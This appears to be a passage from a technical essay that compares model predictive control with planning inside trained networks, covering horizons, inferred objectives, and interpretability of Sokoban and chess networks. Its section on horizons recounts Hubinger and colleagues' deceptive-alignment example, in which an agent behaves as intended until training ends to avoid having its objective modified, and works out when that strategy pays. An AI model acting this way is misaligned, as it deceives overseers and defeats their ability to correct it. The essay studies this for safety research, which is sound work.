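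Correcting the position labels worked best, but someone had to discover what was wrong with them first. A more general approach is to train the model on the planner's own mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues took a planner that uses gradient descent, ran its plans in a simulator, recorded what happened, and trained the world model on the results. They also tried adversarial training, which slightly changes the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error. The model is then trained to predict the right outcome from the changed inputs.

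| Task | Original model | Trained on planner's trajectories | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |

These figures include replanning, so they aren't comparable with the single-plan results above. Training on the planner's trajectories helped only in the maze, which surprised Agrawal and colleagues. They attribute the success of adversarial training to a smoother predicted cost, with fewer local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. On this evidence, showing the model more of the situations planning leads to is not enough.

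Another option is to rely on the model less. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 similar stretches of demonstrated actions. The robot solved at most 87 tasks when they used the model to pick one stretch, and 127 when they averaged all 30 without using the model. Much of the benefit came from choosing demonstrations that ended with the robot's hand in the right place. Without this information about the hand's position, averaging solved only 13 tasks. On PushT and Wall, where the path has to be precise, averaging did much worse than planning.

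### A model that nobody wrote

In all of these systems, the researchers know which part makes predictions. A trained network might have no such part, though its behavior can still depend on a lot of information about its environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that accept a goal as an input and can achieve many different sequences of subgoals. They prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its choices can recover an approximate model of the environment. If P is the true probability of some transition, n the longest sequence of subgoals that the agent handles, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, then the recovered probability is off by at most

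√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability one half, an agent that performs optimally on sequences of 51 subgoals gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. An agent that succeeds half as often gives an estimate within about 0.14. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment.

The recovered model may be patchy, because an agent that is imperfect or handles only short sequences doesn't need accurate information about rare transitions. If the agent is good only at goals it must reach with its next action, its choices may contain no usable information about transition probabilities.

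The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, not how the network stores or uses it. The equivalent of f(x, u), the model's prediction rule, might be spread over many weights and cover only the situations that mattered in training. It might also be mixed with the objective. A network could directly estimate how good each action would be, as Q* does, without separately predicting the next state and scoring it. Someone who found such an estimate inside the network couldn't tell how much of it came from predicted consequences and how much from preferences.

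### Telling a wrong model from a wrong goal

Richens and colleagues point out that a planner's model and goal together determine what it does, and that one can infer the goal from its behavior and model, or the model from its behavior and goal. Behavior alone is often not enough to infer either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about current AI systems, whose beliefs and goals are often both uncertain.

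A small error about the controller's model can badly distort an observer's estimate of its goal. Suppose the one-step controller has a stage cost of x² + u², but its model multiplies the state by 2.2 instead of 2, so it applies −1.78x. An observer who assumes the model is correct will infer a cost that makes −1.78x the best long-run policy on the real plant, which is about 4.5x² + u². This inferred cost gives x² 4.5 times its true weight because the observer missed a 10% error in the model.

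This mistake can also occur in inverse reinforcement learning. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) examines people whose actions reflect a mistaken idea of how a system responds. Standard methods inferred the wrong reward because they assumed that these people understood the system correctly. The researchers recovered the reward accurately by first estimating what the people expected their actions to do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) likewise treats the agent's reward, its beliefs about the environment and the real environment as three separate unknowns.

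*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some other reward function would produce the same reversal with a correct model. So when a wrong model makes an agent prefer the worse policy, an observer can always explain the preference by a bad goal instead.

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by correcting the model and leaving the objective unchanged. If the controller in the example receives the correct model, it switches from −1.78x to −1.618x. A controller that had the cost 4.5x² + u² and an already correct model would keep applying −1.78x.

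Tian and colleagues made this kind of change on the Wall task, where the agent kept ending up on the wrong side of the wall even though its goal was correct. They kept the planner and the cost and trained the world model further on corrected positions, which raised success from 39% to 82%. On a sample of 50 problems, the same amount of further training reached 42% with the original positions and 84% with the corrected ones, so the improvement came from the corrections and not from extra training.

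Without changing the model, Jia and colleagues gave the cost function the real outcomes of plans instead of the predicted ones. In random pairs of one successful and one failed Metaworld plan, the cost function gave the successful plan a lower cost 94% of the time when it used real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, about chance, when it used predicted outcomes. The problem was therefore the model's predictions rather than the cost function.

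The red-door agent shows what such a test might look like for a trained network. In the new maze, it walks to a red object that isn't a door. Perhaps its goal is to reach something red, or perhaps its goal is to reach a door and it wrongly predicts that the red object will be one. Showing it what the object really is should separate the two:

| | Wrong model: wants a door, expects the red object to be one | Wrong goal: wants something red |
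| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the correction | goes to the red object | goes to the red object |
| After the correction | goes to the blue door | goes to the red object |

A change in performance is harder to interpret than a change in destination. If training has tuned the objective around the old model, as in the previous section, correcting the model can make the system perform worse. If the same weights encode both predictions and preferences, editing one may change the other. Giving the agent new evidence through its ordinary inputs avoids that problem, but only works if the agent uses the evidence. An agent whose objective is to reach a door will keep walking to the red object if it doesn't learn from the correction, which is also what an agent whose objective is to reach something red would do.

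## The horizon: why the plan differs from what happens

A predictive controller can depart from its own plan even when its model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant. It replans after every action, so it never reaches the end of any plan.

In the worked example, the plan from x = 1 was (−1.5, −0.5, 0).

| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State in the first plan | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
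| State of the plant | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The plan lets the state return to 1 because the cost leaves out the final state, but the controller never carries out that part of the plan. At the second step it measures a state of 0.5, makes a new three-step plan and applies −0.75 instead of the old plan's −0.5. The state halves at every step, so the plant settles at zero.

If the controller instead carried out each plan in full before making another, each plan would be an exact forecast, but the state would run through 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 over and over. On this plant, the controller does better when it replans before finishing each plan.

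### How the horizon changes the behavior

To see what other horizons do, let P_j x² be the lowest possible cost of the next j steps from state x. With no steps left there is nothing to pay, so P₀ = 0. Adding a step gives the one-step problem solved in the section on the objective, with P_j as the terminal weight. Its total cost supplies the next number in the series:

P_(j+1) = 1 + 4P_j/(1 + P_j)

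Engineers call this a Riccati recursion. It produces 0, 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and so on, approaching 4.236, the long-run cost found earlier. An N-step controller has N − 1 steps left after its first action, so that action is −2P_(N−1)x/(1 + P_(N−1)). The state is therefore multiplied by 2/(1 + P_(N−1)) at every step.

| Horizon N | P_(N−1) | State multiplied by | Long-run cost from x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
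| 1 | 0 | 2 | unlimited |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.333 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.238 |
| infinite | 4.236 | 0.382 | 4.236 |

With a horizon of 1, acting is penalized but its benefit comes after the plan ends, so the controller does nothing and the state doubles. With a horizon of 2, the controller holds the state at its current value. A horizon of 3 is enough to bring the state to zero, and a horizon of 4 works almost as well as an infinite one.

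The table also shows why the states in the three-step plan change by factors of 0.5, 1 and 2. The solver computes the second action as if two steps were left and the third as if one were left, but when the second step arrives, the controller again has three steps ahead of it.

The plan and the behavior agree if the terminal cost is right. With a terminal weight of 4.236, the series stays at 4.236, and the state shrinks by the same factor in the plan and in the plant. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) notes that this holds in general for linear plants with squared costs, and that with other terminal costs the series converges exponentially to its limit. On the example plant, the gap shrinks by about 85% with each extra step. *Local Stability and Convergence of Unconstrained Model Predictive Control* (2022) bases a stability analysis on the same kind of convergence.

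Exponential convergence to the infinite-horizon controller can still start late. *Adaptive Optimal Control* (Bitmead, Gevers and Wertz, 1990) describes an admittedly contrived plant whose state has two growing parts, one of which barely affects the cost. The closed loop is unstable until the horizon reaches 25 steps, because the solver does not correct that part until the plan is long enough for its growth to add significantly to the cost. By about 30 steps, the controller is practically the same as one with an infinite horizon.

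### What the behavior appears to optimize

Hubinger and colleagues state that a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective depends on its mesa-objective and not on the base objective. The example plant allows a simple test of this, because the written stage cost is x² + u² at every horizon. If the written cost determines what the behavior appears to optimize, an observer should infer the same objective whatever the horizon.

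Take an observer who knows the plant, assumes that the controller minimizes its total cost over an infinite future, and fixes the weight on u² at 1. The observer wants the weight q on x² that explains the behavior. For the N-step law to be the long-run optimum, P_(N−1) has to be the long-run cost under the new weight, which requires

P_(N−1) = q + 4P_(N−1)/(1 + P_(N−1))

According to the recursion, the last term equals P_N − 1. The inferred weight is therefore

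q = 1 − (P_N − P_(N−1))

This device comes from work on stability. Poubelle, Bitmead and Gevers (1988) used it in *Fake algebraic Riccati techniques and stability* to prove when such controllers are stable. The "fake" equation, a name Bitmead and colleagues credit to Poubelle, is one step of the recursion rewritten to look like the infinite-horizon equation. They point out that an N-step controller is as stable as the infinite-horizon controller with the substituted weight.

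| Horizon N | P_N − P_(N−1) | Inferred weight on x² | Written weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At N = 4 the controller behaves as if distance from zero mattered a fifth less than its program specifies. At N = 3 the inferred weight on distance is 0, so the cost appears to include only effort. Under that cost, the three-step law has a total of 3 from x = 1, which is the minimum only among laws that bring the state to rest. Doing nothing has a cost of 0, and that is what the one-step controller does. The one-step and three-step controllers therefore have the same inferred weight, although the first lets the state double and the second halves it.

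The inferred weight of −1 at N = 2 would reward distance from zero. No law minimizes such a cost, because doing nothing makes the total fall without limit. Even among laws that bring the state to rest, slower ones always have lower totals. These totals approach 1 as the factor approaches 1, but the two-step controller's factor is exactly 1, so its state never comes to rest.

An observer who allows for discounting gets a more sensible answer. Suppose the weight on x² stays at 1, but each step's cost counts γ times as much as the one before. The N-step law is then exactly optimal over an infinite horizon if γ = P_(N−1)/P_N, which is 0, 0.33, 0.75 and 0.95 for N = 1 to 4. The three-step controller would then be optimizing the written objective with a discount factor of 0.75. This exact match is possible only because the plant has a single state variable. With several, one discount factor usually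 can't reproduce the effect of a short horizon.

The observer could also assume a finite horizon. As an earlier example showed, the law −1.5x also fits a weight of 3 with a horizon of 2. With a horizon of 4, it fits a weight of about 0.46. An observer who overestimates how far the controller plans will therefore infer a smaller weight on distance than the one in its cost formula. An error about the controller's model had a similar effect in the previous section.

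Hubinger and colleagues are right that the base objective no longer affects the controller's actions after training. But the written stage cost doesn't determine the behavioral objective by itself. The horizon, the terminal cost and the model also matter, as does the solver if it stops early. A researcher who found only "x² + u²" inside a network would not know whether the state was going to double or settle. The claim is closer to true if the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the search uses, which here is the entire N-step total. However, that objective covers a different stretch of time at every step, and the controller may never complete the plan that minimizes it at a given step. It is also less useful for prediction.

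All of this applies to nonlinear plants too. In *Stability margins of nonlinear receding horizon control via inverse optimality*, Magni and Sepulchre (1997) used a nonlinear version of the fake Riccati equation to show that several receding-horizon schemes are optimal for an infinite-horizon problem other than the one their designers wrote down.

### A controller that always plans to act later

The gap between plan and behavior can be much worse than a slightly wrong weight. Suppose a warehouse robot with a five-step horizon should move a crate from a loading bay into storage. Waiting has no cost, moving the crate has a cost of 3, and storage adds 0.1 for each step after the move. A terminal cost of 5 applies if the crate is still in the bay at the end of the plan.

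| Step at which the plan moves the crate | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| never | 5.0 |

The best plan is to wait four times and move the crate at the fifth step. The robot carries out the first action, which is to wait. One step later the crate is still on the bay and the horizon again covers five steps, so the robot solves the same problem and waits again. It therefore never moves the crate, even though every plan it makes includes the move.

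Someone who could read the robot's plans would expect the crate to be gone within five steps. The robot keeps leaving the crate, though, because the only penalty for doing so applies at the end of the plan, which it never reaches. An observer who saw only its behavior would therefore predict what it does correctly, despite concluding that its objective has nothing to do with crates.

Adding a penalty for waiting makes the robot stop postponing the move. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, moving the crate at once costs 3.4 and moving it at the last step costs 3.8, so the robot moves it immediately. A fixed deadline also works, because the plans get shorter as the deadline approaches and the robot moves the crate when one step is left. A longer horizon doesn't help, since with 100 steps the best plan moves the crate at the hundredth. Raising the terminal cost to 50 doesn't help either, nor does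 requiring every plan to include the move, since every plan already does.

The robot could also carry out each plan in full, which is the opposite of what helped on the scalar plant. This kind of postponement may be part of why LeWorldModel, which also used only a terminal cost, did worse when it replanned more often.

### Terminal costs and constraints

Stability theory for predictive control consists largely of conditions that rule out such failures. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) summarizes the main results for controllers with an exact model. The first condition is that the stage cost is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. The crate problem reverses this, since the stage cost is zero while waiting and 0.1 per step once the job is finished.

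The second condition is that from any state in the region where plans may end, some allowed action keeps the state in that region and reduces the terminal cost by at least the action's stage cost. With a further technical bound on the plan's total cost, this guarantees that the plant settles at the target.

The proof reuses the old plan. After the controller takes the first action, the cost of the remaining plan is the old total minus the stage cost just incurred. The second condition guarantees that one more action can be added to the end without raising this total. The solver therefore has a plan available whose total is lower than the last one's by at least that stage cost, and it chooses that plan or a better one. The planned total keeps falling until the plant reaches the target.

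On the scalar plant, any terminal weight of 4.236 or more satisfies the second condition. With a weight of 5 and a horizon of one step, the state shrinks to a third at every step, and the long-run cost from x = 1 is 4.25, very close to the minimum of 4.236. The inferred weight on x² is now 1.67, so the controller behaves as if distance were penalized more than in the written cost, instead of less. Bitmead and colleagues show that when the inferred weight is at least as large as the written one, the achieved cost lies between the optimum and the cost that the substituted problem predicts, which is 5 here.

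The condition is stricter than stability requires. A terminal weight of 2 does not meet it, yet the state still shrinks by a third at each step. Making the terminal weight very large does not always stabilize the system. Bitmead and colleagues give a plant with two state variables for which, if both variables have the same terminal weight, a one-step controller fails to stabilize the plant however large that weight is.

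A terminal constraint requires the plan to end at the target, or in some safe region around it. On the scalar plant with a horizon of two steps, the controller plans to go from 1 to 0.333 and then to 0. It takes the first step, measures 0.333 and makes a new plan to reach zero in two more steps. Because this repeats at every step, the actual states are 1, 0.333, 0.111, 0.037 and so on, and the plant never quite reaches zero, although every plan does. This is similar to the crate problem but harmless, because the distance to zero falls to a third of its previous value at every step.

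Constraints can also leave the controller without a plan. If actions must lie between −1 and 1, a three-step plan can reach zero only from states within 0.875 of it, and a four-step plan only from states within 0.9375. A controller with a horizon of 3 therefore has no allowed plan from 0.9, although a four-step plan could still reach zero. If the model is exact and a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, because the controller can follow the rest of the old plan and then stay at zero.

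Bitmead and colleagues tried an older method by Kwon and Pearson on the contrived plant that needed a horizon of 25. The method, which amounts to using an infinitely large terminal cost, stabilized the plant at any horizon of two steps or more.

These guarantees also assume that the solver finds the best plan. *On the Stability of Nonlinear Receding Horizon Control* (Westenbroek, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is unrealistic for the local, gradient-based solvers that engineers generally use on nonlinear systems. A planner inside a trained network would presumably be no better at finding the best plan.

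### When a longer horizon helps

Without a terminal cost or constraint, the second condition can't hold, but a long enough horizon can take its place. Grüne gives a test based on how the minimum cost of a plan grows with its length. The test produces a number α. If α is positive, the plant settles and the achieved cost is at most the optimum divided by α. α approaches 1 as the horizon grows, provided those minimum costs stay bounded.

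For the scalar plant, α is −2 at N = 3, even though the plant already settles at that horizon. It first becomes positive at N = 6, where it is about 0.08. The test guarantees a cost within 36% of the optimum at N = 10, but the actual cost is already only 0.05% above the optimum at N = 4. We should expect a wide margin because the test covers every plant with the same minimum costs, including some that are much harder to control.

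Adding one step to the horizon doesn't always make a controller safer, either. *Monotonicity and stabilizability properties of solutions of the Riccati difference equation* (Bitmead, Gevers and colleagues, 1985) gives a case in which the recursion starts and ends at stable solutions but passes through an unstable one. The paper is about filters, which estimate a state from noisy measurements, but the same mathematics applies to control. A controller can therefore be stable at a horizon of 1 and unstable at 2.

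An inexact model further complicates the choice of horizon, because each additional step adds a prediction that may be wrong, while a short plan relies more heavily on the terminal cost. In *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems*, Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2026) derive an upper bound on the resulting loss. In many cases the bound is lowest with either a single step or an infinite horizon, depending on whether the model or the terminal cost has the larger error. When an infinite horizon gives the lowest bound, a moderate finite one can come close.

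The scalar plant shows both effects. Suppose the controller's model is 2.5x + u, as in the section on the objective, while the plant follows 2x + u. These are the long-run costs from x = 1:

| Horizon N | Terminal weight 0 | Terminal weight 4.236 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unlimited | 5.09 |
| 2 | 5.86 | 5.73 |
| 3 | 5.05 | 5.82 |
| 4 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| infinite | 5.83 | 5.83 |

With the terminal weight correct for the real plant, a one-step horizon is best, and each extra step makes control worse. Without a terminal cost, the best horizon is three steps, between the extremes that the bound of Shi and colleagues suggests. A short horizon makes the controller correct too weakly, the wrong model makes it correct too strongly, and at three steps the two errors nearly cancel. This is consistent with the bound, which describes the worst case.

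If training selected the horizon along with everything else, the result here would be a horizon of 3. Giving that controller more computation after training, so that it could plan further ahead, would raise its cost by up to 15% with no change to its objective or model. Many AI systems can use more computation in deployment than they used in training, so this may be a practical concern for any that plan internally.

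### Learned values beyond the horizon

Hu and Linnemann (2002), in *Toward infinite-horizon optimality in nonlinear model predictive control*, proved that for a suitable set of starting states, the closed loop is optimal over an infinite future even if the terminal cost equals the true later cost only near the target.

For a complicated robot nobody can write the true cost down, but a network can learn to estimate it. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) combines a planner that has an accurate model with a learned value function, which estimates the total future reward from the state where a plan ends. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, γ is the discount factor and H is the number of steps planned, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

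2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the limit is 198 for a plan of one step, about 5.3 for 32 steps and about 2.2 for 64. With a longer plan, the value function can therefore be much less accurate for the same limit. The formula assumes the planner's model is exact, so it does not account for the harm from longer plans shown in the table above.

The learned value function also helps the planner. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated humanoid had to get up from the floor. With a short horizon and no learned values, the planner found a quick way to sit up but got stuck there, because no plan within the horizon led from sitting to standing. With the learned value function and the same horizon, the humanoid consistently stood up.

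The humanoid's planner never simulated most of the future that its choices depended on. A value function learned in training summarized that future as a single number at the end of each plan. If such a value function favored the wrong long-term outcomes, a researcher could examine the short search and see nothing wrong with the stage rewards or the plans.

### Three meanings of "horizon" in a trained system

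In a hand-written controller, the horizon is a number in the program, but for a trained system the word can mean at least three different things.

The closest match to N is planning depth, the number of steps that the system's internal search, if it has one, looks ahead. A step can cover more than one action. LeWorldModel makes five predictions to cover 25 actions, and a more abstract planner might represent an afternoon's work as one step. Depth is therefore a poor guide to how much time a plan covers.

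Discounting is a property of the objective that determines how much later results count, whether or not the system simulates them. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a result 100 steps away a little over a third of its full weight, and a system can have that objective while searching three steps deep or not searching at all. Neither the discount factor nor the search depth can be inferred from the other, since the theorem of Kordabad and colleagues shows that an undiscounted planner with adjusted costs can match a discounted objective.

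Heavy discounting can cause the same failures as a short horizon. On the scalar plant with an infinite horizon, letting the state grow forever is optimal when the discount factor is below one third. Kordabad and colleagues mention a discounted controller that was unstable for some discount factors even though its costs met the usual stability requirements.

Reinforcement learning often divides training into episodes, such as one maze or one game, after which the environment resets. Even if training scores a system only within each episode, the system may end up with an objective that extends past the episode's end.

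Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which all three matter. An agent moves around a small grid for five episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can modify the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B in either of them, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, training leaves its objective unchanged and it can reach B in the remaining three episodes. An agent that knows all this does best by behaving as intended until training is over, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

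The strategy depends first on an objective that extends beyond the current episode. Without one, the agent goes straight to B and training corrects it. Hubinger and colleagues consider it unclear when training would favor such objectives. They think this is most likely when the training setup requires them, for example when actions have permanent effects on later episodes.

The agent also has to look far enough ahead. If it counts only the first three episodes, it reaches B once whether it goes there immediately or waits, so it has no reason to prefer waiting. If it counts four, waiting is better, by two visits to one. Finally, it can't discount later episodes too steeply. If each episode counts for γ times the one before, waiting to visit B in the last three is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, compared with 1 for going to B at once. Waiting is better only if γ is above about 0.68.

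A learned value function could in principle replace the deep search here, as it did for the humanoid. An agent that planned one episode ahead would still wait if its value function assigned a high enough value to being unmodified after that episode. But the humanoid could practice standing up, whereas this agent would have to value a situation that never occurs during training. Hubinger and colleagues think an agent would be unlikely to discover by exploration that the threat of modification can end. It would have to work this out by reasoning or start out expecting it, and a value function fitted only to past episodes would help it little.

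## What has been found inside trained networks

An engineer can identify the plan, the model and the cost function in an MPC program. In a trained network, researchers can inspect only the weights and the activations, which are the values the network's units take for a particular input. To show that the network contains a search, they have to find weights and activations that play the same roles as the plan, the model and the cost function.

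A convincing case would have four parts:

- Researchers can read the network's future actions from its activations before it takes them.
- When they change those activations, the network's behavior changes to match.
- The network represents more than one option, and something in it settles which one it uses.
- Something in the network predicts what actions lead to, as a model does, and something determines which results win, as an objective does.

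In probing, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something, such as a future action, from a network's activations. In an intervention, they change some activations while the network runs and see whether its output changes.

A successful probe is weak evidence of planning by itself. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no planning, yet a probe could predict many of its future outputs. Similarly, the controller that multiplies the state by −1.5 stores no plan, but a probe could work out its next actions from the measured state alone. From a state of 1, the next three will be −1.5, −0.75 and −0.375 unless something disturbs the plant.

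Interventions can mislead in the opposite direction, because one that has no effect may just have come too early in the computation. For example, if someone overwrites the starting guess of a controller that solves a quadratic program, the solver still finds the same plan and the action stays the same, whereas overwriting the finished plan changes the action at once.

### A network that learned Sokoban

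The most detailed evidence so far comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The networks use the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with 32 grids of numbers called channels, and each grid has one cell for every square of the level. A cell's new value depends mainly on the three-by-three block of cells around it, so most information moves one square at a time. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move and carries its activations over to the next move.

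Researchers trained these networks by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn more reward, without giving them a planner or a model of the game. The reward is 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. The trained networks nevertheless behaved as if they planned. For example, the solve rate rose by 4.7% when the network processed the first image ten times before it moved.

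In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of a trained agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square of the board, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers stored for that square in one layer, but it predicted far better than a probe that received the same square of the board itself.

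Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed as the network ran, and in some levels the network replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. In 200 levels the agent could walk a short or a long route, and in another 200 it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference it chose the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. With random patterns of similar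 size, it did so in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels. They repeated the change on the short route at every step, so the experiment doesn't show how fast the network would have restored its own plan.

### How the routes form

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a separately trained network of the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, which they call path channels, store routes directly, so they mostly didn't need probes. High activity at a square in a "box down" channel means that the agent will push a box down when it reaches that square. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, which lets the network store two different pushes for the same square at different times.

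To test whether the network needs these stored routes, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier computation and let the network recompute them from the current image. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Chen's solver also did much worse without its old plan.

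Editing the channels could also make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing the box and agent channels together worked 88.1% of the time. Editing the agent channels alone worked only 53.2% of the time, probably because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Because the routes are visible in single channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read from the weights how the network builds them:

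1. **Starting.** The network turns the image into activity next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extending.** Learned weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, copy activity to the next square along a route. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
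3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The extension weights carry it back along the route, which weakens the route and lets another one take over.
4. **Choosing.** If two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. The paper calls this winner-takes-all.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps by disrupting them. In one level, a route growing back from the target ran into a dead end, and the network normally abandoned it for a route that worked. When they forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. In another level with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other within a few steps. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

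Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most showed the same pattern of mutual suppression. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, at least for this design and this game. In the main network, the suppression pattern appeared after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

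### The Sokoban network beside MPC

| | MPC | Sokoban network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate plans | Sequences of actions that the solver lists, samples or adjusts | Partial routes that grow, weaken and compete on one grid |
| Model | A function that predicts the next state from a state and an action | Weights that move activity one square in the direction of a push, with negative activity where a push is impossible |
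| Objective | A written formula for the cost of a plan | No separate formula found; activity from the targets strengthens routes and obstacles weaken them |
| Horizon | N steps, set by an engineer | No set number; some channels cover up to 10 moves and others 10 to 50 |
| Replanning | A new search after each action, often from the old plan | Three passes through the layers before each move, starting from the stored routes |

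The last row is the closest match. The network keeps its old plan, much as a warm-started controller does, and the new position of the agent or box produces activity that cancels the completed part of the route. The search is spread over many actions, as it was for the gradient solver that made one update per decision.

The horizons differ more than the table shows. An engineer can make the same solver plan further by raising N. In the network, activity fades as a route gets longer. The network solves a zigzag level on grids up to 15 squares wide and fails on all larger ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, it solved these levels up to a width of 25. With a much larger increase, the routes could get stuck in loops and the activity became chaotic. The network has learned a procedure that works on levels larger than the 10-by-10 ones it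 trained on, but the strength of its weights is tuned to the training size.

### Search or something that resembles it

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have shown conclusively that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They argue that the path channels act as a learned value function as well as a plan, because they carry positive activity back from targets and negative activity back from obstacles, and the strongest activity determines what the agent does. They add that this value function differs from the reward because nothing in it corresponds to the 0.1 penalty per step.

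The agent still usually takes the shorter of two routes, because activity spreads at a limited speed and a shorter route connects sooner. To separate length from speed, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network in a state that already contained two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both lacked their last two squares, the network picked the long one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, it picked the short one. In ordinary levels the route that connects first is generally also the shorter one, so the difference is harmless here and appeared only with an artificial starting state.

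The missing penalty is weak evidence against calling this a search. Breadth-first search, a standard way to find a route on a map, explores outwards one step at a time and stops when it reaches the destination. If every step counts the same, it finds the shortest route without calculating and comparing the lengths of complete routes. The order in which it explores determines which route it finds, as the speed of spreading does in the network.

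A better objection is that the Sokoban network may not meet the requirement that the objective be explicitly represented. An engineer can score any plan with an MPC controller's cost formula, but nobody has found a part of the Sokoban network that scores a whole plan. The same activity records where a box should go and how promising that is, and the aim of putting boxes on targets is built into the weights that start routes at targets. Similarly, in the controller that solved its equations directly, the cost was absorbed into the coefficients.

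The network's goal is adjustable in a narrow sense. The network can handle targets in new places, and Bush and colleagues saw it form plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared or vanished. But it has no input through which someone could set a different goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets. With MPC, someone could do that by changing the cost function, without changing the solver.

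On balance, the network seems to search. It holds several possible routes, drops those that fail and acts on the one that remains, and interventions support each step. It is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense only if activity in the path channels counts as an explicit objective, which is a generous reading. A skeptic could fairly call the network a route-finding procedure for grids that training has specialized for one goal.

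Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, and sometimes moving the agent by one square changes which plan the network picks for no apparent reason. This gap matters because the order in which to move the boxes is often the hard part of a Sokoban level. If the network compares whole strategies anywhere, it probably does so when choosing that order.

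### Look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Researchers have mostly studied its policy network, the part that proposes moves, with the tree search switched off. This network has learned to predict which moves the tree search examines most, so it resembles the networks that engineers train to imitate an MPC solver. It could have learned only which moves the search tends to choose, without learning to look ahead itself.

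In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs that the network looks ahead. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace one square's activations with those from a slightly altered board. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, turned out to be unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among most other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle was on average equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the second move with 92% accuracy.

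This was early evidence that an ordinary game-playing network can use its own future moves to choose its current one. The evidence came only from positions that the network solved and that had one clearly best line of play, so it couldn't show whether the network compares different lines.

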